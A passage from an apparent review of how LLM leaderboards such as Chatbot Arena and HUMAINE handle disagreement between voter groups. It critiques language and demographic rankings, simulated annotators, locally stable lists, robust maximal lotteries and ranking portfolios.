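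Moondra and colleagues tested their rankings on the same votes used to fit them, which also makes rankings for small groups look more accurate than they are. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores can match nearly all of 50 votes and still predict new votes poorly. The same caution applies to their proposal, covered in a later section, to replace the global ranking with a small set of rankings. A fairer test would compare each language's ranking with the ranking of a random group that has the same number of votes on the same pairs of models, using votes that neither ranking was fitted to.

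Moondra and colleagues acknowledge two of the limits. Some groups have no votes linking certain models. Among Italian creative-writing prompts, for example, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini and o3 beat an Amazon model, but no votes compared a model from the first pair with one from the second. The fitted ranking still put all four in order. The data also do not identify voters, so the researchers treat each vote as a separate user and cannot distinguish lasting differences between people from inconsistency in one person's votes.

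The paper reports that, among languages with at least 100 votes, the share of votes that the global ranking predicted acceptably varied by language but hardly depended on how many votes the language had. This is some evidence that the global ranking fits some languages better than others, but it does not show that the separate rankings for languages with few votes are reliable.

Differences between groups are easier to tell from noise when the groups are larger. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) used the same public release of votes but kept only the four most common prompt languages (English, Polish, Russian and Chinese). It also kept only 23 models, so that each pair had enough votes. It lists pairs of models whose order reverses between languages. These pairs have the highest estimated chance of a reversal, so they overstate how much a typical pair changes.

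### Taste, task and skill in a language

Suppose Arena voters prefer model A on English prompts and model B on Polish prompts, with enough votes to rule out chance. This could be because Polish speakers like a different style of answer, or because they use Arena for different tasks, such as translation. It could also be because model A writes poor Polish, which English speakers would dislike just as much if they could read it.

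Only a difference in taste supports the argument that people want different things from the same prompt. If model A writes poor Polish, its developer can improve it without making anyone else's answers worse. If the tasks differ, the prompt may be enough to select the right kind of answer. The cause of the difference matters less to a Polish speaker choosing a model today, because a reliable Polish ranking is useful in every case.

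An evaluator could separate the three by changing one thing at a time.

| Keep the same | Change | If preferences change, the likely cause is |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answers | Person | Taste |
| Person and language | Task | Task |
| Person and task | Language | The models' skill in each language |

Comparing how the same person judges answers in different languages requires bilingual judges. In Arena's data, the person, prompt and language all vary at once, because visitors write their own prompts in their own languages. The rankings by Gârbacea and colleagues cover only English prompts, but they don't separate users' tastes from their tasks, since one user may ask mostly about history and another about code. Even if a split-half test found stable personal rankings, it would not show whether the users had different tastes or just asked different questions.

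### Evidence of lasting differences

When several people judge the same answers, differences between their judgments can't come from differences in their tasks. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, seven students each compared the same 60 pairs of short stories, one by a reasoning model and one by an older or simpler model. The reasoning models got 55 percent of their votes, but the share ranged from 37 to 80 percent across individual students.

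If all seven students had shared a 55 percent leaning, each person's result would have a standard error of about 6 points. The lowest and highest results are nearly three and four standard errors from 55 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the spread. The students also differed in which qualities best predicted their overall choice, with engagement and authenticity mattering more to some than to others. But they finished within a week and judged each pair only once, so the study cannot show whether they would still disagree about particular stories after a second reading.

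*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested whether a person's past judgments help predict their other judgments. It gave language models examples of one annotator's labels and had them predict more of that annotator's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. As a control, it used examples from other annotators.

| Labels being predicted | Accuracy with eight examples from the same person | Accuracy with eight examples from other people |
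|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Harmlessness | 50.1% | 46.0% |

The paper describes this individual variation as "genuine—but modest". An advantage of about four points may understate it, since eight examples can show only part of what a person likes. But some of the advantage may come from how people use the labels. For helpfulness, always guessing an annotator's own most common label was right 46 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for always guessing the most common label overall.

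An annotator's habits can be stable without affecting which answer they prefer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates disagreement into item difficulty, each annotator's stable tendencies, and how particular annotators respond to particular items. In its case study, stable tendencies and consistent patterns of agreement between annotators accounted for more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. One such tendency was strictness in judging other people's labels. A strict annotator who marks every answer down by one point still ranks the answers in the same order, so strictness alone would not change a pairwise vote.

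Evaluators can check whether a person's ratings are consistent even when nobody has rated the same item twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much a person's ratings vary within one theme of harmful content with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. If the two are about equal, the theme is of little use for predicting how that person will rate the next item. This test is weaker than having people rate the same item twice, because a person may have good reasons to rate two prompts on the same theme differently.

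The evidence supports the claim that some people have lasting preferences that a pooled score hides, but not the stronger claim that most Arena users or all language communities have their own rankings of models. No published study appears to have asked a large group of Arena users to judge the same answers twice, so it is unknown how much of their disagreement would last.

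## Separate results for groups and for individual users

If some people's preferences differ in lasting ways, the most direct remedy is to publish a ranking for each group or let users build rankings around their own needs. Either approach requires far more votes than a single leaderboard, or an assumption that makes up for the missing votes.

### A leaderboard that records who is voting

Prolific, a company that sells researchers access to paid participants, built the HUMAINE leaderboard to see how model rankings change depending on who votes. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work there, describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The company has a commercial interest in concluding that evaluators should recruit representative samples, but it has published its data for others to check.

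The study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom and had them compare 28 models. It set recruitment targets for 22 groups, called strata: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person can belong to an age group, an ethnic group and a political group at the same time.

Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three exchanges (the median was six), they answered five questions by picking a model or declaring a tie. Four questions covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about which model won overall. Prolific paid £9 an hour and a typical session took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25 in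 pay.

The list of models dates from around mid-2025 and includes Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and a June 2025 version of Mistral's Magistral Medium. The ranking is too old to help anyone choose a model now, but the differences between groups are still of interest.

### Shared scores and group adjustments

Fitting a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group would leave few votes for each ranking, the problem that made many of the language rankings in the previous section unreliable. Petrova and colleagues instead fitted one hierarchical model to all the votes. It gives each AI model a score shared by everyone, plus an adjustment for each group. When a particular person compares models A and B, A's advantage is

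a = (s_A − s_B) + (g_A − g_B) / √3

where s is the shared score and g is the sum of the adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps three adjustments together on roughly the same scale as one. The chance that A wins is then

P(A wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^−a + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. Suppose two models have equal shared scores, and a voter's groups give A adjustments of 0.2 for age and 0.1 for politics, with no others. A's advantage is 0.3/√3, or 0.17, and A should win about 59 percent of that voter's decisive comparisons.

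The fit also pulls each group's results towards the average, most strongly for groups with few votes. As a simplified example, suppose a model wins half its comparisons overall, and its true win rate typically varies between groups by 5 percentage points. In one group, it wins 60 percent of its comparisons.

| Votes in the group | Standard error | Estimate after pulling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 52% |
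| 100 | 5 points | 55% |
| 2,500 | 1 point | 59.6% |

With 25 votes, a result of 60 percent is probably mostly luck, so the estimate keeps only a fifth of the difference. This prevents extreme rankings for small groups, but it also makes a small group that really is unusual look more ordinary than it is.

The last step reweights the results to match the census. Recruiting similar numbers from every group gives small groups a larger share of the votes than of the population, and as the earlier example of programmers showed, a group's weight can decide which model ranks first. HUMAINE therefore weights each group's adjustments by its census share and computes its overall ranking from the resulting scores. That ranking still describes a representative individual, someone whose adjustments equal the population's average, but this individual is based on the census instead of on whoever chose to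 vote.

### What changed between groups

Model rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank in an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. In the US, Magistral Medium ranked first among people aged 18 to 34 and fifth among the oldest group. In the UK, it ranked second among the youngest group and tenth among people aged 55 and over.

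Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro led the overall ranking, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best model, and it also came first among older people in both countries. Petrova and colleagues report that it led on all five questions, although they rank a DeepSeek model first on communication style in their discussion section. A developer choosing one of the 28 models for everybody would probably have picked Gemini with or without the group results. But the 95.6 percent, like Arena's margins of error, measures confidence in the overall score rather than agreement among voters.

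Rank changes can also exaggerate differences, because many lower-ranked models had scores too close to separate. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the result for age, since political and ethnic groups of similar size produced much smaller shifts. But participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have been asking for different things. The study collected 119,890 answers to its five questions, or about one comparison per participant, so it cannot show whether the same person would vote the same way again.

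The results also depended on the question asked. Grok 3 ranked second on task performance but eighth on communication style. On trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of comparisons were ties, compared with 10 percent when people chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom give people a reason to judge a model's safety, so ranking models on safety for each group would require prompts designed for that purpose.

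### How many votes a group needs

When two models each win about half of the votes between them, the 95 percent margin of error on the win rate is about 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes.

| Votes from the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |
| 10,000 | ±1 point |

Comparing two groups takes more votes than measuring one, because both results are uncertain. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real 10-point difference, an evaluator needs about 390 votes from each group. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same probability takes about 1,570 from each.

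A leaderboard that estimates each of 28 models' win rates to within 5 points needs about 384 comparisons per model. Each comparison involves two models, so one group must supply about 5,400 comparisons, at a cost of some £12,000 in participants' pay at HUMAINE's rate. HUMAINE's groups each supplied between 1,848 and 2,636, or 132 to 188 per model. This gives a margin of error of 7 to 9 points before the hierarchical model adds information from other groups.

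Reporting results separately for each group also produces more apparent differences by chance. An evaluation with 22 groups and 28 models has 616 group results. If all the groups had identical preferences and an evaluator calculated each result independently, about 31 would still fall outside a 95 percent margin.

Combining traits makes the shortage much worse. Three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36 combinations in the US. The UK has five political affiliations, which makes 60 combinations there and 96 in total. Petrova and colleagues had a median of 105 observations per three-way combination. Spread over 28 models, that is fewer than eight comparisons per model, with a margin of error of about 36 percentage points. Adding two genders and three levels of education would make 576 combinations. Measuring every model to within 5 points in each combination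 would take about 3.1 million comparisons and £7 million in pay.

HUMAINE avoids this expense by assuming that the adjustments for each trait add up, so that being over 55 changes a Democrat's preferences by the same amount as a Republican's. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption by looking at how often people declared ties. After allowing for each trait separately, they found that combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7 percent of the variation in tie rates between groups of Americans. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50 percent. Some of that may be chance, because the data included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Tie rates also don't show which model people preferred, so the test can't establish whether preferences between models add up.

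### Rankings that users set for themselves

Someone choosing a model for a particular job may care more about what voters asked than about who they were. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 Arena votes on 53 models from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. They used AI models and some manual correction to sort the prompts by topic into 53 categories and 400 smaller ones. About 30 percent of the prompts were about programming and AI. More than 1,000 were simple greetings, and voters still chose a winner in 79 percent of those.

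Rankings for some categories closely matched the overall ranking, with correlations above 0.93 for home maintenance and applied engineering. The correlation was only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five in that category. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30.

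Jung and colleagues then built an interface in which users choose the categories that matter to them, give some of them double weight and see how the ranking of models changes. Users can also open individual prompts to check that a category matches their needs. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI each tried it in a 45-minute interview, choosing among ten models for a use such as a customer service chatbot. One participant, evaluating models for mathematics teaching, removed topics too advanced for the intended students. Another, who had thought Claude Opus was the best model, found that Gemini Pro did better in the chosen categories.

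Participants liked being able to focus on their own needs, but the study had no comparison group and did not test whether they chose better models. The votes may also be poor evidence for some tasks. When AI graders judged one answer to a mathematical question right and the other wrong, voters chose the right answer only 74 percent of the time, and giving mathematics more weight would not correct those mistakes.

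The interface reweights prompts but not the people who wrote them, so a teacher who selects tutoring questions gets the combined preferences of everyone who asked such questions on Arena, including people with quite different ideas of a good explanation. This helps when users have different tasks, but much less when they prefer different answers to the same kind of question.

Small categories also have few votes. The 400 categories average about 340 votes each, or 13 comparisons per model, which gives a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points. One participant noticed a model with a 100 percent win rate and ignored it because the sample was small. A less careful user could keep changing the categories until a favorite model came first. If two models are equally good and each of 53 independent categories has a 5 percent chance of showing a false difference, the chance that at least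 one category shows a false difference is 93 percent. Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose categories that reflect narrow goals or the biases of their organization.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, similarly lets visitors filter rankings of ten models by the age of the user in the scenario, and the order changes when they do. But the conversations are simulated and an AI judge scores them against fixed criteria, so the filtered rankings show how models behave towards users of different ages, not which models those users prefer.

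### AI models standing in for groups

A simulated annotator is an AI model prompted to judge answers as a member of a group or as a particular person. Simulated annotators cost little, and thousands of them could judge the same answers, which would remove the differences in topic that complicate HUMAINE's results. In 2024, Lee, Kim and Kim proposed a cautious way to use them in *How to Reflect Diverse People's Perspectives in Large-Scale LLM-based Evaluations?* An evaluator would recruit a few very different people, collect their judgments and backgrounds, and check that the simulated versions agreed with them before adding others.

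Findings are mixed on whether AI models can represent groups. *Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers available before December 2024. Some had AI models imitate people, and others tested how well the models served different groups. Of the papers, 29 percent reached a positive conclusion, 31 percent reached a negative one, and the rest found that models represented only some groups.

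The positive papers often lacked the detail needed to support their conclusions. Thirty percent did not break down their results by group. Another 35 percent did not specify which gender categories they studied, and 47 percent did not specify the racial ones. Only 11 percent included anyone other than men and women, compared with 22 percent of all the papers. An overall score can hide a serious failure for a small group. If a simulator is right 90 percent of the time for a group that makes up 95 percent of the sample, and half the time for everyone else, it is still right 88 percent of the time overall.

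Sen and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate how representative the models are. Their evidence is about how researchers tested and reported on their models, many of which are now old, so it does not show that current models would fail.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that adding a demographic label to the prompt sometimes moved predictions in the wrong direction. The method worked poorly for people aged 50 and over, which is worrying because HUMAINE found its largest differences by age. The paper recommends treating AI labels as flawed estimates and correcting them with human labels, with more human labels collected from the groups the model predicts worst.

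Imitating a particular person is even harder. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested AI copies of real people, built using detailed information about each person. Across 19 studies with 1,784 participants, the copies matched their originals better than simple demographic descriptions did, but the average correlation was only 0.20, according to the abstract reproduced by The Living Library. The copies were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. They also tended to answer like an average member of a group, such as an average woman, instead of like the individual they were copying, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

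AI models may predict averages better than individual answers. According to QUT, an Australian university, a *Nature* study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar found that models such as GPT-4 predicted the results of many social science experiments well. But a simulator can get a group's averages right and still misrepresent its members. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) compared simulated answers with the World Values Survey. Training a model on demographic data brought the share choosing each answer closer to the real figures, while prompting it with a persona was slightly better at reproducing which answers went together. Neither method matched the human pattern of which answers went together. An evaluator needs that pattern as well as the totals to tell whether the same people dissent every time.

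The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, has designed a test, described in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, of whether models can predict the spread of opinion within a group. A model receives a description of a group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and the group's answers to earlier survey questions. It then predicts what percentage will choose each answer to a new question, and the test compares the prediction with the real percentages. Neither the framework's announcement nor the organization's review of 2025, *Democracy and AI*, reported any results. The test so far uses surveys of opinion about AI, so even a high score would not establish that a model can predict which chatbot answers a group prefers. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) also points out that there is no agreed standard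 for when a simulation is representative enough to use.

Evaluators also need to check each simulated group against real people from that group. A test against a pooled sample would tend to reject simulated groups that represent a minority well. In *AltRA-Test*, such a test rejected the minority's judge even when that judge made fewer random errors than the annotators.

### People inside the averages

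Even perfectly accurate group results are averages, and people within a group can disagree. Suppose that 60 percent of younger people and 40 percent of older people prefer model A to model B, and that the two groups are the same size. The pooled vote is evenly split, so giving everyone the same model gives 50 percent of people the one they prefer. Giving A to younger people and B to older people raises that share to 60 percent, but 40 percent of each group still get the model they don't prefer. Age accounts for only 4 percent of the variation in votes in this example.

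Choosing a model for someone based on their group's ranking can also turn a modest difference between groups into a stereotype. A 60-year-old programmer may have more in common with younger programmers than with other 60-year-olds. A person's own votes would be better evidence, but most people cast few votes, as *Personalized Benchmarking*, described in the previous section, shows. Asking people what they want, or letting them switch models, avoids guessing from their age or ethnicity.

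Group results require personal information too. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, which uses HUMAINE data to test a ranking method explained in the next section, reports that each vote in the public release includes the annotator's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. Narrow combinations of these can describe very few people. The 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, divided among three age bands, would average fewer than nine per band. The privacy risk grows if an evaluator also publishes what people wrote, since an AI model classed 12.9 percent of HUMAINE's conversations as about health or medicine. Withholding results for small combinations would protect the people in them, but it would also leave out some of the minorities that separate results are meant to show.

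## Rankings and model sets that represent sizeable groups

Reporting results separately for each group gives readers many lists, and someone has to decide which groups get one. Researchers have proposed three ways to produce a single short result that still reflects disagreement, without giving each model one quality score. A locally stable leaderboard chooses its top models so that every large group likes at least one of them. A maximal lottery gives each model a probability of being chosen. A portfolio is a small set of rankings that together fit most of the votes.

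### Lists that no large group would change

Haghtalab and colleagues assume that people try the first few models on a leaderboard and keep the one they like best. For both of their invented populations from the first section, Bradley-Terry ranks a, b and c as the top three. In the split population, where 60 percent of people rank the models from a to f and 40 percent in reverse, the minority likes those three models least. In the other population, the same three suit everybody because each person's favourite is among them.

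Local stability distinguishes the two cases. A list of k models is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer the same excluded model to everything on the list. For a list of three, the limit is 33 percent. In the split population, 40 percent of users prefer f to a, b and c, so the list of those three is not locally stable. A stable list of three must contain both a and f, and the third model can be any other.

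The protection depends on how far down the list people look. For a list of one, the limit is 100 percent, so every model passes and someone who always uses the top-ranked model gains no protection. For a list of two, the limit is 50 percent, so a and b pass even though 40 percent of people dislike both. A group of 40 percent gains protection from the third place onwards, and a group of 10 percent only from the eleventh.

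A user also counts as represented if only one model on the list is good for them. *A few good choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) proposes an adjustable version of this test that compares an excluded model with each person's second or third favourite on the list instead of their first. This gives people more choice, but the list has to grow roughly in proportion.

Because the two populations produce the same totals, an evaluator can't tell from pooled votes whether a, b and c form a stable list. The evaluator has to ask the same person to compare f with each of the three.

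### How the algorithm fills the list

Haghtalab and colleagues adapted an algorithm from *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (2019), which treats the list as a committee that voters elect. The original needs every voter's complete ranking. The adaptation samples users and asks each of them for a limited number of comparisons. It works in rounds:

1. Set aside about half of the k places for the first round, half of the remainder for the second, and so on.
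2. Find a random way of drawing lists of that round's size that is stable on average for the users who are still unsatisfied. Such a lottery exists even when no single list is stable.
3. Among the lists that the lottery might draw, choose the one that leaves the fewest users unsatisfied. A user is satisfied if their favourite on the chosen list is at least as good as their favourite on a randomly drawn list in about a quarter of draws or more.
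4. Add the chosen models to the final list, set the satisfied users aside, and repeat for everyone else.

Each lottery contains at least one list that leaves no more than about a quarter of the users unsatisfied. The unsatisfied group therefore shrinks to at most about a quarter of the population, then a sixteenth, then a sixty-fourth, while the number of places only halves each time.

In a round with n places, at most 4/n of that round's users can become satisfied and still prefer a given excluded model to everything chosen. The first round has k/2 places, so the limit is 8/k of the population. The second has k/4 places, so the limit is 16/k of the remaining quarter, or 4/k of the population. Later rounds add at most 2/k, 1/k and so on, so less than 16/k of the population can prefer a given excluded model to everything on the final list.

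### A guarantee too weak for short lists

The guarantee of 16/k is 16 times weaker than the 1/k that exact local stability would allow. For any list of 16 models or fewer, 16/k is at least 100 percent, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a top ten. Sampling error raises the factor from 16 to about 19 or 39 in the two settings that Haghtalab and colleagues work out.

Turning committees into a ranking weakens the guarantee again. The method selects committees of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more models and lists their members in that order, skipping models already listed. Every top-k list then contains a committee at least a quarter of its size, which multiplies the factor by 4, to at least 64. The public Arena release from 2025 covers only 53 models, so the theorem would not rule out any ranking on a leaderboard of that size.

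Better lists exist. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proves that any election has a set of six candidates such that no majority prefers the same outsider to all six. For a list of ten, its formula limits the share of voters who prefer the same outsider to all ten to about 37 percent, still well above the ideal of 10 percent. Song and colleagues have since improved the known bounds. These results assume complete rankings, which no leaderboard collects.

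Haghtalab and colleagues also considered a stronger rule that would give a group that agrees on its favourites more places the larger it is. They proved that no deterministic procedure can check whether a list of k models satisfies this rule, even if it can ask random users to rank any k models at a time.

### The simulation built from Arena votes

In simulations, the algorithm did far better than its guarantee. One simulation used the top 20 models in the Arena release. Haghtalab and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to each of the 20 largest prompt categories, then generated users whose rankings varied randomly around their category's ranking. When users' rankings stayed close to their category's, the overall Bradley-Terry leaderboard was unstable at k = 4 and k = 5. With more variation it was unstable only at k = 5, and with a great deal of variation it was always stable. Two new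 ranking methods, the one described above and a simpler one that adds models one at a time, kept every list stable.

The category rankings suggest that the violations came from excluding a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The preview was the favourite in two categories, with 17 and 13 percent of the users, but the overall leaderboard ranked it sixth and the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro first. So about 30 percent of users preferred the preview to every model in the top four or five, which exceeds the limits of 25 and 20 percent. The preview would not cause a violation at k = 3, where the limit is 33 percent, or at k = 6, where it is on the list.

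The leaderboard still served these users fairly well. In the larger of the two categories, their second choice was the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already at the top. Local stability depends on whether people prefer an excluded model, not on how much they prefer it, so leaving out an early version of a listed model can count as much as leaving out a favourite with no substitute. The simulation confirms that Bradley-Terry can violate local stability on realistic data, but it is weak evidence that Arena's leaderboard leaves a large group without a model it likes.

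The new methods would also need more comparisons from each voter than Arena now gets. In example runs, one method used 39,080 simulated users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each, and the other used 74,150 users, who made a median of 5 and a maximum of 45. In the data behind the personal rankings, very few Arena users voted even 25 times. The algorithm must also choose each user's next pair based on earlier answers, so it can't simply run on old votes.

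It also assumes that people never contradict themselves, although they often did in the repeat test described earlier. Someone with no preference among four models will still choose f over a, b and c one time in eight, and would then look like a supporter of f.

### Choosing a model by lottery

Maximal lotteries need only the pooled result for each pair of models. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for drawing a model, chosen so that no rival model or mixture of rivals beats the drawn model on average in the pooled votes. The idea builds on the even mixture of answers in the second section, which has the same property.

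To find the lottery, an evaluator first computes each pair's margin, which is wins minus losses, divided by the number of votes. An 80–20 result gives a margin of 0.6. The evaluator then treats the margins as payoffs in a game where two players each pick a model, and computes the safest strategy. If one model beats every other model head to head (a Condorcet winner), it gets all the probability.

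A maximal lottery therefore does not help a minority that is always outvoted. In the split population above, 60 percent of people prefer a to every other model, so a gets a probability of 1 and f gets 0.

The result can also change abruptly with the mix of voters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* illustrates this with three models and two language groups that disagree about only one pair of models.

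| Contest | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80–20 | 80–20 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80–20 | 80–20 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80–20 | 20–80 |

If English speakers cast 45 percent of the votes, model 3 beats model 1 by 53 to 47 and the pooled results form a cycle. In a cycle of three, each model's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Those margins are 0.6 for model 1, 0.06 for model 2 and 0.6 for model 3, so the lottery gives them probabilities of about 0.48, 0.05 and 0.48. If English speakers cast 55 percent of the votes, model 1 beats both other models and gets all of the probability. Model 3's probability therefore falls from nearly half to zero when the vote shares change, even if every voter's preferences stay the same.

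### Protecting the worst-served group

The paper's remedy is a robust lottery, which maximises the win rate against the strongest rival under the least favourable mix of groups. The parameter ρ controls how far the mix may move from the one in the data. When ρ is 0, the result is the ordinary maximal lottery. When ρ is 1, the mix may consist entirely of any one group, so the lottery maximises this win rate for the group it serves worst. In the example, the fully robust lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0).

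| Lottery over models 1, 2 and 3 | English speakers, win rate against toughest rival | Spanish speakers, win rate against toughest rival |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 50% | 20% |
| (0.48, 0.05, 0.48) | 34% | 37% |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 40% | 40% |

Compared with using model 1 for everybody, the robust lottery doubles the Spanish speakers' guaranteed win rate and lowers the English speakers' by 10 points. No lottery can guarantee more than 50 percent, because the rival could always be the same lottery.

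A better guarantee does not necessarily make users happier. The robust lottery gives model 2 a third of the probability, although 80 percent of each group prefer model 1 to model 2. It includes model 2 because Spanish speakers prefer it to model 3, which beats model 1. This makes sense for a company that fears losing Spanish-speaking customers to model 3, but a user who draws model 2 would probably have preferred model 1.

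A service that can see which group a user belongs to can do better with a separate lottery for each group. For example, using Model 1 for English speakers and an even mixture for Spanish speakers would guarantee both groups 50 percent. A service can see the language of a prompt, so robust lotteries are most useful for differences that it cannot see or should not ask about.

### Results on Arena and HUMAINE votes

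The paper applied robust lotteries to 37,109 Arena votes on 23 models, grouped by the four most common prompt languages. The ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fully robust one spread it over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes left out of the calculation, the worst-served language's win rate rose as ρ increased. The best-served groups' win rates fell by an amount that the paper calls "modest" and shows only in a graph.

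The robust lotteries' win rates also dropped less on new votes. An ordinary maximal lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points lower on the held-back votes than on the votes used to compute it. For the fully robust lottery, the drop was about 2 points.

The pattern was similar for HUMAINE's voters, whom the researchers grouped by ethnicity and, in a further test, by politics. They did not group voters by age, the factor that mattered most in HUMAINE's own analysis, so these tests probably understate what a robust lottery could achieve for HUMAINE's voters.

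The choice of ρ is partly a value judgment. The paper gives a formula for how large ρ must be to cover chance error in the estimated group shares, which comes to about 0.02 for the Arena data. A much larger ρ protects small groups but lowers the average voter's win rate, and more data would not resolve whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

The method needs reliable margins for every pair of models within every group. Twenty-three models make 253 pairs, so the 2,565 Chinese-language votes average about ten per pair.

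Such small numbers also affect the paper's evidence that languages disagree. The paper measures disagreement by a reversal rate, the chance that two randomly drawn voters come from language groups whose majorities favour opposite models. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the rate was 42 to 47 percent. The rate cannot exceed 50 percent, and once the majorities differ, it depends only on how many votes each side's groups cast, so these figures do not mean that almost half of the voters disagreed.

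The most disputed pair was Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. Most of the 54 English votes favoured Opus, while most of the 32 votes in other languages, including 5 in Chinese, favoured Flash. The probability of drawing one voter from each group is 2 × (54/86) × (32/86), or 47 percent, and it would be the same if each majority had won by a single vote.

In four of the five pairs, one model ranked higher in English and the other ranked higher in the remaining three languages. If two models were equally good in every language, this split would still happen by chance about one time in eight. Forty evenly matched pairs among the 253 would be enough to produce five such splits.

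### A few rankings instead of one

Moondra and colleagues keep Bradley-Terry but use several rankings, which together form a portfolio. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner a probability of at least 1 − λ, where λ is the error the evaluator will accept. With λ at 0.35, that probability must be at least 65 percent. A portfolio covers a vote if at least one of its rankings does.

Their greedy algorithm starts with 389 candidates, made up of the global ranking and the language and task rankings described earlier. It repeatedly picks the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered, until it reaches a target such as 95 percent of all votes. The resulting portfolio may not be the smallest possible, but it is larger by at most a known factor, which grows slowly with the number of votes.

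At λ = 0.35, five rankings covered over 96 percent of 89,193 decisive votes, while the global ranking covered 21 percent. The five came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five "preference clusters".

Five rankings could reach that figure without any clusters. Suppose every vote is a coin flip, and the evaluator randomly picks rankings that make confident predictions about every pair. Each ranking places the winner higher half the time, and a portfolio fails only when all of its rankings place the loser higher.

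| Rankings in the portfolio | Coin-flip votes covered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 5 | 97% |

A ranking and its reverse together cover every possible vote, because each vote agrees with one of them. In the split population described by Haghtalab and colleagues, these two rankings would correspond to the two real camps. They would also cover every vote in the other population they describe, but would not correspond to anyone in it.

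Coverage also favors overconfident rankings. If 60 percent of voters prefer one model to another, a ranking that predicts exactly that covers none of their votes at λ = 0.35. A ranking that wrongly predicts 99 percent covers 60 percent of the votes, with no penalty for the rest. As an earlier section explained, the candidates for small groups tend to have extreme scores. The global ranking's scores are less extreme. Multiplying them all by a large number would leave the order of the models unchanged and could raise the ranking's coverage from 21 percent to as much as 64 percent, the share of votes that went to the more popular model in each pair.

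The more fundamental problem is that the evaluator matches each vote to a ranking after seeing the vote. A second example in the paper uses COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, to predict who will reoffend. One portfolio of prediction models wrongly flagged nobody, while the best single model wrongly flagged 21.6 percent of those who did not reoffend. But the portfolio counts as right about a defendant if any of its models was right, and a court would have to choose a model before knowing whether the defendant would reoffend.

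A fairer test would choose the ranking in advance, from the prompt's language or from a person's earlier votes, and score it on new votes. It would also help to require one ranking to fit all of a person's votes. If a user cast ten votes at random, one of five arbitrary rankings would match all ten only about 0.5 percent of the time, so high coverage on that test would be evidence of clusters.

Moondra and colleagues also select small sets of models, and report that one set of six covers twice as many votes as the global top six. Because each vote compares only two models, they use the 389 rankings to estimate whether the voter would have liked any of the others. The comparison is also doubtful because Gemini 2.5 Pro alone covers 16.2 percent of votes in one of their sets but 10.6 percent in the global list, at the same λ. A model should cover the same votes in both, so the two lists do not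 seem to use the same measure.

### Near-copies of a model

Developers often release several versions of a model, which can distort a leaderboard even if all voters have the same tastes. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that a developer can gain from entering identical copies of a model even when votes follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Each copy receives different votes, so their scores vary by chance, and the developer benefits from whichever copy scores highest.

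For example, suppose chance error in a model's score has a standard deviation of 5 Elo points. The better of two copies will score about 3 points too high on average, and the best of five about 6 points too high. Scores near the top of Arena are so close together that an error of this size could move a model up several places.

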